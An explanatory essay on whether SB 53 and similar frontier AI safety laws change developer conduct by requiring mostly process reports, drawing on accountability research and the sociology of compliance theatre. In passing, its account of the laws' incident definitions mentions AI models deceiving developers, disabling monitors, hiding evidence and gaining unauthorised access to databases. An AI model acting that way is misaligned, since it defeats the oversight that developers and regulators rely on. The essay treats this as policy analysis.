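# Do required AI safety reports change developer behaviour when they cover process rather than outcomes?

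## What must AI developers report, and how much of it is process?

In frontier AI safety reporting, companies that build the most capable AI models disclose how they handle severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, large autonomous cyberattacks and the loss of human control over a model. The leading companies did this voluntarily for some years, until California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) made it compulsory on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed very similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules.

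Under these laws, companies must report mostly on process (what they plan to do about a risk and what they have done) and less on outcomes (how well a safeguard performed when measured, or what harm occurred). Companies can file every process report on time without changing anything they do as a result.

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the predecessor of SB 53, and commissioned a group of experts to write a policy framework. SB 53 follows that group's June 2025 report. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 drops several of SB 1047's provisions: safety procedures before training begins, annual third-party audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, the ability to shut a model down completely, and penalties that rise with the cost of computing. An analysis for the California State Assembly fairly described SB 53 as "very light-touch".

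*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning behind the lighter version. AI changes so fast that lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. On this account, SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. Companies design their own risk management and disclose it, and government bodies check their claims.

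### Four steps from plan to consequence

A company can report on a safeguard at four very different points. Suppose a developer wants to stop a model that can answer detailed microbiology questions from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The developer builds a filter, a smaller program that checks each request and answer and blocks the dangerous ones.

The *plan* is what the developer intends to do. For example, if tests show that a model could give expert-level help with a pathogen, the company will switch on a filter before release and pay outsiders to attack it. An *activity* is something the developer did, such as having twelve biologists spend three weeks trying to get past the filter, or having a committee approve the release. A *test result* is a measurement, for instance that the filter let through 4 in every 1,000 dangerous requests, or that the biologists needed 30 hours on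 average to get past it. (These numbers are made up.) A *consequence* is an event in the world, such as a user getting past the filter and obtaining usable instructions, or somebody releasing a pathogen they made with the model's help.

Process reporting covers plans and activities, and outcome reporting covers test results and consequences. A company can honestly report its plans and activities for a filter meant to prevent biological attacks even if the filter hardly works. Test results depend on how well the filter works, although attackers may find a trick that the testers missed. Consequences are what people care about, but a count of zero biological attacks could mean that the filter is good or that no terrorist has yet tried to get past a bad one.

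Scholars of regulation call laws that work mainly through plans and activities management-based regulation. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) contrasts this approach with two more familiar types of rule. A regulator can prescribe a technology (every model must carry this filter) or set a performance standard (no filter may let through more than one dangerous request in 10,000). Under management-based regulation, the regulator instead makes each firm analyse its own risks, write a plan and follow it. SB 53 is a fairly pure example of this approach.

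### SB 53, duty by duty

The statute, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to frontier developers, defined as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

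The duties also cover only "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The act does not cover ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice or discrimination.

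| Duty under SB 53 | Who must do it | Place on the scale | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Large developers | Plan | The public |
| Follow the framework | Large developers | Activity | No separate report |
| Transparency report: basic facts | All frontier developers | Off the scale (product information) | The public |
| Transparency report: risk summaries | Large developers | Activity, plus test results | The public, with redactions |
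| Summaries of risk from internal use | Large developers | Activity, perhaps test results | State emergency office |
| Critical safety incident reports | All frontier developers | Consequence | State emergency office |
| No materially false statements | All frontier developers | Every step | Not a report |

A safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework", is a company's published document on how it identifies, tests for and limits catastrophic risks. Large developers must cover ten topics in it, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that apply at those thresholds, the review before a release or heavy internal use, the role of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. The developer must describe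 its plans for each topic, but the act sets no minimum standard for any of them. On a plain reading, a company could comply by stating that it uses no outside assessors, and it could set its danger threshold for biological weapons wherever it likes.

The plan has some force because the developer must follow it, and failing to do so is itself a violation. If a company's framework promises that outside biologists will attack the filter before every release, and the company releases a model without them, it has broken the law. The duty therefore covers what the company does as well as what it plans. But it is only as strict as the company's own wording, so a promise of "appropriate testing" would be hard to break.

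Developers may also change their commitments. They must review the framework at least once a year, and if they materially modify it, they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The act does not require advance notice or bar changes that weaken a commitment.

A developer publishes a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, often as part of a longer "system card" or "model card", which the act allows. Every frontier developer must include seven facts, among them the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarise the catastrophic risk assessments they ran under their framework, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to fulfil the framework.

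The summary of results is the only item in the public documents that is worded as an outcome. The act does not name a test, a unit or a pass mark for it, or specify whether it must contain figures. For the filter, a developer could publish the share of dangerous requests that got through, or it could write that its assessment found the remaining risk acceptable. Both look like summaries of results, but an outsider could check the first against later tests and could do very little with the second. The legislature wrote in its findings that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was required, but the act makes reporting mandatory without standardising it.

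Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must then describe what kind of material they removed and why, so far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Biological tests are an obvious candidate for redaction, because a detailed account of which requests get past a filter would also help people evade it. A responsible company therefore has good reason to withhold some of the most informative figures about how well the filter works.

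Transparency reports are due only when a developer makes a model available to others. For models that a company uses in-house, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company specifies. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the public never sees them. They may contain test results or only an account of activities, depending on what the company assessed. Developers only have to summarise assessments that exist, and the obligation to carry one out comes from what the company wrote about internal use in its framework.

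#### Critical safety incidents

Consequences enter the law through incident reports. A critical safety incident, in the statute's definition, is any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
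- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Any frontier developer that discovers such an incident has 15 days to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report covers only the date, why the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Individual reports are exempt from public records requests. From 1 January 2027, the office will give the legislature and the governor an annual anonymised and aggregated account of the incidents.

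The definition of a critical safety incident sets a high bar. If a user gets past the biological filter and obtains working instructions, and the developer notices a week later, the developer has nothing to report, because nobody has been harmed and the model has deceived no one. If the user then makes ten people ill, the developer probably still has nothing to report, since a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The theft of a model's weights would not count until somebody was hurt. Ziosi notes that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Such an intrusion counts only if it causes damage on the catastrophic scale, injures someone after a loss of control, or involves a model deceiving its developer in the way the fourth item describes.

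The fourth item is the exception because it requires no injury. A developer that catches its model disabling a monitor and hiding the evidence may have to report this even if nothing has gone wrong outside the company. For misuse by people, though, the law leaves a gap between the summary of results at release and a disaster, because developers have no duty to report how often a safeguard fails once the public is using it.

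#### False statements and penalties

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The act excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The ban applies at every point on the scale. A developer that invented the filter's failure rate would be liable, but the ban does much less about published results that are true but vague.

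Only the state Attorney General can sue for penalties, and only large developers are liable for them. Penalties depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's revenue. A company is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. The act does not penalise a poor test result, or the harm in an incident that the company reports on time. A developer whose filter failed half its tests could lawfully release the model, provided that its framework allowed the release and that it told the truth.

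The act also gives the state sources of information besides the company's own reports. Members of the public may report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which may, but need not, review them. Developers may not retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of such incidents for telling the Attorney General or federal authorities that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger, if the employees have reasonable cause to believe this. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such concerns.

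SB 53 requires large developers to cover ten topics in a framework and eleven items in a transparency report. Only one of these 21, a summary of results, is an outcome. Incident reports also cover outcomes, and the quarterly summaries, which the public cannot read, may do so too. SB 53 is therefore mostly, but not purely, a process law. What it reveals about outcomes depends a good deal on how much companies choose to put into the summary of results.

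### What New York, Illinois and the EU add

The three states' laws follow the same template. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a draft bill that would make the three states' approach federal law, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* from the GW Regulatory Studies Center. John Bailey compares the three laws in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He thinks mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

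| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, by type of harm |
| Compulsory yearly audit | No | No | Yes | No |
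| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed from California's law. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she had already agreed changes with the legislature, and she objected in her signing memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definitions, framework topics and transparency report almost word for word. Unlike California's law, it requires developers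 to describe their approach "in detail". Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe that one has occurred.

The larger change is a new office inside New York's Department of Financial Services, which will administer the act. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office, naming their owners and contact people, and must share its running costs. The office can also write rules, and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, such as information from after a critical safety incident. So New York could move its reports towards outcomes without passing another law. California's act contains no comparable power over what developers publish.

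The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the yearly audit that California dropped along with SB 1047. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied, where it has deviated, and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The act also requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, which would at least make it easier to compare companies' results.

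Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) correctly describes this as a move from transparency to verification, but the auditor verifies compliance only with the act's reporting section. For the filter, the auditor would establish whether the biologists spent three weeks attacking it and might catch a misleading account of what they found, but would have no mandate to decide whether the filter is good enough. California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that they regulate the auditors and do not require any developer to hire one.

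The EU's AI Act differs more because it requires some developers to test their models whatever their own frameworks say, whereas California requires developers to run the tests that their frameworks promise. The Act's stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a status it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents.

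Independent experts drafted the accompanying Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and, for each model, a report with evaluation results and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk. They need to publish summaries only so far as this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the regulator receives more than California's does, and the public may receive less. The Act also defines a serious incident much more broadly, including the death of one person, serious harm to someone's health and serious damage to property or the environment, so the ten people whom the filter's failure made ill would count. Fines are also much larger. A company with $10 billion in annual turnover could be fined 3 per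 cent of that, or $300 million.

### What "changing behaviour" can mean

People often mean different things when they say that a reporting law works or doesn't. One meaning is that companies publish different documents. For example, a developer that had no safety framework now has one, or its transparency report now includes a section on internal use. Anyone can check this by comparing the documents from before and after the law. The comparison needs care because the California legislature acknowledged that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, and a framework dated 2026 may be the 2024 version reissued.

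Reporting requirements can also change the work companies do. The developer of the biological filter might hire testers it would not otherwise have hired, delay a release until they finish, or give a safety team the power to stop one. Documents are weaker evidence of this kind of change, because a company may be writing up tests that it always ran. Better evidence comes from employees, auditors and regulators, or from decisions that go against the company's commercial interests.

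The last change, and the purpose of the laws, is a reduction in risk. The filter stops more dangerous requests than it would have without the law, and someone is less likely to make a weapon with the model's help. Test results are direct evidence of this change, while plans provide almost none. A company can write new documents without doing new safety work, and it can do more work without lowering risk, for example by doubling the hours it spends testing a filter against tricks that attackers have stopped using. Even if risk fell, that alone would not show that the reports caused it, since companies also improve their filters because customers, insurers and their own staff want them to.

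## How could reporting a process change what a company does?

Requiring a company to report on its process could change its conduct in five ways. Writing the plan may make the company analyse a risk it had never thought through. Once the plan is public, the company risks a penalty if it lies or breaks its commitments. Safety staff can cite the plan to their managers, and outsiders can compare it with what the company does. Governments can use many companies' plans to write better rules. All five depend on conditions that a reporting law cannot guarantee. Money is probably the biggest obstacle, since the most important safety steps often delay a release.

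### Writing a plan as a way of thinking

The developer with the biological filter, for example, must describe in its framework the threshold at which a model's abilities become dangerous. To do so, it must decide which test measures the ability, what score counts as expert-level help, and who halts the release if the model reaches that score. While drafting, the team may notice that all its test questions are in English, or that nobody has the authority to halt a release. If the company fixes those problems, writing the framework has changed its conduct before any regulator reads it.

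The main hope behind management-based regulation is that a company will learn something from writing its plan and change what it does. This only works if the company hasn't already done the analysis and the people writing the plan can act on what they learn. If the legal department drafts the framework from a description of current practice, nobody learns anything from writing it.

Required reports may prompt little new analysis at the leading developers. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, whose recommendations SB 53 follows, that disclosure adds little burden for companies because they already produce much of the information for their own use. If so, a duty to publish it won't make them think much harder about risk. The requirement should have more effect at companies that had done less analysis. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier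 AI*, contrasts Anthropic, which already published detailed risk assessments voluntarily, with xAI, which critics had faulted for opaque safety testing. That testing may still have been good, but outsiders had no way to tell.

### Experiments on answering for a process

Psychologists have tested a version of this idea on individuals by comparing people who expect to explain how they reached a judgement (process accountability) with people who expect someone to check whether it was right (outcome accountability).

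*Effects of process vs. outcome accountability, responsibility, and identifiability on solution quality* (Potter, 1998) describes an early experiment of this kind, which Siegel-Jacobs and Yates ran in 1996. Participants read background information about a person, only some of it useful, and estimated the probability that the person held a particular attitude. The researchers told one group that an interviewer would later ask how and why they had used the information. They promised another group feedback on its accuracy, with a prize for the top five performers. A control group answered anonymously.

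The people expecting an interview gave better-calibrated probabilities, meaning that when they said 70 per cent, they were right closer to 70 per cent of the time. They also used irrelevant information more often. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, had already found that people who had to justify their predictions used more information of every sort, and that the useless details made their predictions less extreme. A company that has to justify itself might similarly add tests that have little to do with the risk.

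Most of the early experiments favoured process accountability, but Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), who reviewed them in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, doubted that the advantage would survive in real organisations. Participants in the laboratory usually did not know what the interviewer would regard as a good method, so they had to think about any objection that might come up. Employees generally know which procedures their superiors approve of and can follow them without thinking. The interviews may also have made participants feel respected, while some outcome groups only got the chance of a bonus. Tetlock told the journalist Beck (2017) that accountability almost always influences decisions, "but it's not always good". He thinks it helps when people know, before they decide, that they will answer to an audience they respect and whose views they do not know.

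Conditions under SB 53 seem closer to those in the office than in the laboratory, because the act lists the topics a framework must cover, a company can read its rivals' frameworks before writing its own, and no official evaluates the reasoning.

#### The forecasting tournament

Tetlock's research group later ran a much longer test in a forecasting competition sponsored by the US intelligence community's research agency. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 people could forecast the answers to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned people to the three main groups, all of which took the same 90-minute training in good forecasting practice.

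The outcome group was scored only on accuracy, and the process group on following good practice. Half of the process score came from activity, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources, and half came from other forecasters' ratings of the participant's written reasoning. A mixed group was scored equally on accuracy and process.

The researchers measured error on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (as wrong as possible). Someone who gives a 75 per cent chance to an event that then happens scores 0.125. When the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group, these were the errors:

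| Group | Average error |
|---|---|
| Answered for accuracy | 0.28 |
| Answered for both | 0.30 |
| Answered for process | 0.33 |
| Answered for nothing | 0.41 |

The people in the last row are a loose comparison, because the researchers recruited them separately and did not train them. The outcome group's lead over the process group grew over the months. Among individuals, as opposed to group averages, the overall gap was small, and on one of the two accuracy measures it could have been due to chance.

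In every group, people who reported more frequent use of the recommended practices made better forecasts, but scoring people on their process did not produce the best forecasters. It did make people better at explaining their forecasts. Readers changed their own forecasts after 10.6 per cent of the explanations they read from the process group, compared with 8.2 per cent from the outcome group, and 85 per cent of the changes were improvements whichever group had written the explanation.

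#### Other results, and what carries over to companies

Several other studies weaken the early case for process accountability. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that process accountability improved judgement in simple tasks but not in complex ones. In Potter's experiment, on an open-ended problem about parking, people who had to justify their process chose worse final solutions than people who were accountable for the solution or not accountable at all. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, found in two experiments, with 144 and 110 people, that having to justify an estimate made people less confident but changed neither their accuracy nor the method they used.

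Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, pooled nine experiments, including the tournament, and found no overall difference in performance between outcome and process accountability. Outcome accountability did better on complex tasks, by 0.48 standard deviations, and process accountability did better on simple ones, by 0.96. This pattern agrees with de Langhe and colleagues, but the numbers deserve little weight because results varied widely between experiments, the list of experiments gives identical group sizes for two unrelated studies, and the raters scored inventing ideas for a new product as the simplest task. The analysis excludes Siegel-Jacobs and Yates because their paper lacked the necessary figures.

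Managing catastrophic AI risk is an extremely complex task that also involves a lot of chance and politics. Chang (2017), in *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability*, found that accountability generally did not improve performance on highly random or politically charged tasks and sometimes made it worse.

These findings may apply only partly to companies. The people who write safety frameworks can slip into approved phrases as easily as participants in a laboratory study. But the forecasters had nothing to gain from a wrong answer, while a developer may lose a great deal of money if its tests give an unwelcome result. The forecasters also found out about three times a month whether they had been right, whereas a developer may never find out whether its safeguards prevented a biological attack.

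A company can find out within days how often its filter fails under attack. The tournament is therefore a reasonable argument for reporting test results alongside plans, especially since the mixed group did nearly as well as the outcome group. It gives little support for judging companies by counting catastrophes, which are too rare to learn from in the same way.

### The price of a broken promise

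A company that has thought clearly about a risk may still not want to pay to reduce it, but publication and the law can give it a reason to. Suppose a developer promises that outside biologists will attack the filter for three weeks before every release, and then releases a model after only one week. Under SB 53 the company has broken the law, and it breaks the law again if it claims to have kept the promise. The law deters this only if the promise is specific enough to break, somebody finds out it was broken, and breaking the promise costs more than keeping it.

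The last condition can be written as a simple inequality. A company that cares only about money carries out a costly step it has promised if

p·F + R > D

Here p is the chance that the state catches the company breaking its promise, F is the fine, R is everything else the company expects to lose by breaking it, and D is the cost of the step, mostly from delay.

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.5, F is $1 million (the most that SB 53 allows per violation), and D, the cost to the company of two more weeks of testing, is $50 million. The expected fine is then $500,000, so R must exceed $49.5 million. R is an average over cases where the company is caught and cases where it is not. If the other losses also arise only when the company is caught, again with a probability of one half, they must exceed $99 million in each such case. $50 million is a reasonable guess for D, since a company with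 $10 billion in annual revenue takes in about $190 million a week.

| Illustrative case | p | F | D | R must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two more weeks of testing | 0.5 | $1 million | $50 million | $49.5 million |
| The same, with certain detection | 1 | $1 million | $50 million | $49 million |
| A cheap step, such as a review meeting | 0.5 | $1 million | $0.4 million | Nothing |
| Two more weeks of testing, with a fine on the EU's scale | 0.5 | $300 million | $50 million | Nothing |

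Better detection barely helps when the fine is this small. By itself, the California fine can make companies take cheap steps that are largely paperwork, such as holding the meeting, filing the summary and publishing on time. For anything that delays a profitable release, nearly all the pressure has to come from R. The EU's fine would be enough without R if the broken promise also breached the EU's rules and the regulator imposed close to the maximum.

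The inequality leaves out one more option, rewriting the promise. Since SB 53 does not require advance notice of changes, the developer could drop the three weeks of testing, release the model, and explain the change afterwards without owing a fine. R therefore has to include a penalty for visibly weakening a promise as well as for breaking one. A company that expects this penalty can avoid it by making a vague promise from the start.

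#### What R is made of

Lawsuits can cost a company far more than any fine in SB 53. Bommasani and colleagues describe how American tobacco companies spent money casting doubt on the evidence that smoking was harmful, even though their own research had confirmed it. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, for payments estimated at $200 billion to $240 billion over the next 25 years. But strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer had emerged in the 1950s, more than forty years before the settlement. The prospect of such a distant penalty would hardly have influenced a tobacco executive in 1955, and it may have just as little influence on an executive deciding whether to release a model this month.

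Customers and investors can act faster. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, risk assessments and transparency reports may become normal expectations in procurement, fundraising and acquisitions. If a bank or a government department will not buy a model without a credible report, a scandal over a false one could easily cost the developer $50 million in lost contracts. This is a forecast, though, and it depends on buyers reading the reports and caring about biological risk, even though the harm rarely falls on them. Fear of a stricter law and the chance that good researchers will leave also add something to R.

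### Employees, rivals and the press

R has no effect if nobody notices the broken promise, and the company's own staff are best placed to notice. If a product manager wants to release a model before the biologists have finished, a published framework lets the head of safety say that releasing it today would break state law, when otherwise she could only give advice. She still can't stop the release, but she has a much better argument, and the company's lawyers have a reason to take her side. For this to work, the framework has to state plainly what must happen before a release, and she has to take part in the decision and be safe if she reports the matter outside the company.

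Before SB 53 existed, Bommasani and colleagues noted that many whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but a company that releases a model in defiance of its own safety policy may not be breaking any law, so employees who report it may be unprotected. SB 53 fills much of this gap for large developers by making a breach of their framework a violation. It also stops developers from using contracts to silence the employees it protects. Tran recalls the backlash of May 2024, when OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements that would have barred them from criticising the company, even over public information.

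On a plain reading, the act protects only employees who work on these risks. That leaves out the twelve outside biologists, who would know better than anyone that the company had cut their time from three weeks to one.

Outsiders have less information. A journalist can see that a company released a model without a transparency report, but not how long the biologists worked, unless someone tells her. Bommasani and colleagues expect competition to become a "race to the top" once companies disclose their safety measures and third parties verify them, since anyone who falls short of best practice will stand out. They also cite an index that scored 14 major developers on transparency in 2024, with averages of 47 per cent for risks and 31 per cent for the measures taken against them, so there was plenty of room for disclosure to make comparison easier.

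Companies will compete on safety only if their promises are comparable, their actions are visible, and someone rewards the company that does best. Rivals have the expertise to judge a published framework, and they can use it to copy the best practice or to see how little they can get away with. If every competitor promises one week of outside testing, a company that promised three has a commercial reason to cut back.

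### What a government can learn

Supporters of SB 53 rely heavily on the last mechanism, which does not depend on any company behaving better straight away. Like the Carnegie report, Bommasani and colleagues start from the dilemma of regulating too early or too late. They propose policies that produce evidence, including public disclosure, access for outside researchers and reports of harm after release.

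They describe three ways disclosure helps a government. The government can check what it is buying when it purchases AI. It can see what developers already do about a risk and judge whether a further rule is necessary. It can also direct its few investigators at the companies whose conduct looks worst. For example, if four of five developers already hire outside biologists, a legislature knows that a rule requiring this is feasible and whom it would affect.

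The California Report provides decent evidence that this can happen. To argue that the danger had grown since Governor Newsom's 2024 veto, it quoted the companies' voluntary documents. Anthropic had written in February 2025 that its next model might well need stronger safeguards, and in May it reported adding them. OpenAI had written in April that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 that September.

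Those passages were useful because they combined process with outcomes. The companies' frameworks defined a danger line in advance, and the test results showed readers how near the models were to it. The writers could not have learned from a framework alone that anything had changed. Their historical cases support this. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 per cent while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty. The public lacked the findings, and a process report could have truthfully listed a serious climate research programme without disclosing them.

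Learning also requires a reader with time, expertise and the power to act. According to Tran, SB 53 directs the California Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law every year, which gives at least one agency that job. Brookings asks whether regulators can keep up with models that change monthly, and whether the reports will become boilerplate. Bommasani and colleagues take seriously the charge of "transparency washing", or pursuing disclosure that never leads to real change. They recommend clear standards, publication, and a concrete plan for how officials will analyse the disclosures and base decisions on them.

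Even when reporting helps turn voluntary practices into law, the process is slow. By one account, Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, the United States did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968, and society has only a fraction of that time to settle the rules for AI. A developer also has a reason to disclose less if it believes the voluntary practices it reports will soon become legal requirements.

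## When does safety paperwork become compliance theatre?

Reporting can improve a company's conduct only if there is some connection between what the company writes down and what it does. In compliance theatre that connection is missing, and the company satisfies the rule on paper while its conduct, or the risk, stays the same. Sociologists have studied this since the 1970s, and much of their work suggests it can happen without anyone lying.

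### Why organisations adopt structures for show

In the classic explanation, *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many of their departments, policies and procedures because people expect a proper organisation to have them, whether or not they help with the work. A company with the expected structures finds it easier to get loans, customers and official approval, while a company without them looks negligent. Their examples include a No Smoking sign, which protects a building's owner from charges of negligence even if nobody enforces it, and an econometric forecast that no one reads but that a manager can cite after a failure as proof of prudence.

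The expected structures often get in the way of the work because general rules fit particular tasks poorly. Organisations cope by decoupling, which means they keep the formal policy, let staff do the job as they see fit, and avoid looking closely at whether the two match. Meyer and Rowan predicted that such organisations would set vague goals, keep inspection to a minimum and let data on results disappear. They wrote that hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates. Outsiders often go along with this because accepting a certificate is easier than inspecting the work.

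"Institutionalized Organizations" (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that an organization's formal procedures tend to separate from its actual work mainly where results are hard to judge. By that reasoning, a frontier developer should treat product quality and catastrophic risk quite differently. Customers find out within days whether a new model writes better code, so the company has to be good at that. But nobody can see whether the model has become slightly less likely to help someone kill thousands of people, so a company can earn much of the credit for managing that risk just by having the documents and committees that people expect of a responsible developer.

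Meyer and Rowan offered a theory, with hypotheses for others to test. *Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) examined strategic planning in a random sample of 200 charities around San Francisco. Ninety-three had a plan or were writing their first, in some cases because a funder demanded it. Some directors believed fervently in their plans, while others failed to put them into practice. So the same kind of document can guide work in one organisation and go unused in another. *Faking it or muddling through* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinationals and found that companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice for different reasons, sometimes intentionally and sometimes not.

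### How auditors and courts can reward the show

Audits may not prevent compliance theatre. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors often examine an organisation's system for checking its own work rather than the work itself, because the system produces records they can inspect. Organisations then reorganise to produce the right records. According to Bromley and colleagues, Power saw the creation of special units to deal with auditors as an early sign of decoupling.

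*From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide on releases and a separate Frontier Governance Framework to address Californian and EU law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. Having separate documents is weak evidence of theatre, since a company may sensibly want one text for its engineers and another for regulators. The evidence would be stronger if nobody consulted the document with legal force before a release.

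Courts can also reward compliance theatre. The legal sociologist Lauren Edelman studied American employers after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but left it unclear what an employer had to do to comply. Employers set up equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, and personnel managers promoted these as protection against lawsuits. Judges gradually came to accept such structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked, so employers had in effect helped to set the standard by which courts judged them. Edelman and her colleagues found that this deference grew in federal rulings between 1965 and 1999.

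SB 53 leaves plenty of room for compliance theatre, since it sets no minimum standards for frameworks and excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A judge deciding what was reasonable will probably look at what other developers do. If they all describe their testing in the same vague terms, vagueness may become the legal norm. New York City's rule on audits of hiring algorithms left even more to companies, since employers largely decided for themselves whether it covered them.

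### Policy without practice, and practice without effect

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguish two kinds of decoupling in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). In policy without practice, an organisation adopts a rule but doesn't follow it. In practice without effect, it follows the rule, but the activity does little for the goal it is meant to serve. They think practice without effect is now more common and more consequential. People want organisations to monitor and evaluate more activities, including those whose effects nobody can clearly see. These organisations become more complicated, constantly reform themselves, and often divert resources from their main purpose.

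Process reporting can have both gaps. Suppose the developer that promised three weeks of outside attacks on its biological filter has a filter that lets through 4 in every 1,000 dangerous requests before testing starts. These figures are also made up.

| What the company does | Did it take the promised step? | Requests let through afterwards | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for three weeks and fixes the weaknesses | Yes | 1 in 1,000 | None |
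| Tests for one week and fixes what it finds | No | 3 in 1,000 | Policy without practice |
| Tests for three weeks using tricks the filter already blocks | Yes | 4 in 1,000 | Practice without effect |
| Skips the testing and builds a better filter | No | 1 in 1,000 | Policy without practice |

An auditor who asks only whether the company took the step will flag the second and fourth companies and pass the third, which has the worst filter in the table. The fourth company broke its promise and deserves some blame, but its users are as safe as the first company's. The auditor needs the third column to see how bad the third company's filter is and how safe the fourth company's users are, and process reports don't have to include that column.

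Checking more strictly that companies follow the required steps can even make those steps less effective. If the third company expects an inspection, it will spend its money on proving that the three weeks of testing took place, with signed timesheets and minutes of every meeting, and its testers will have less time to invent new attacks.

### The Nimrod safety case

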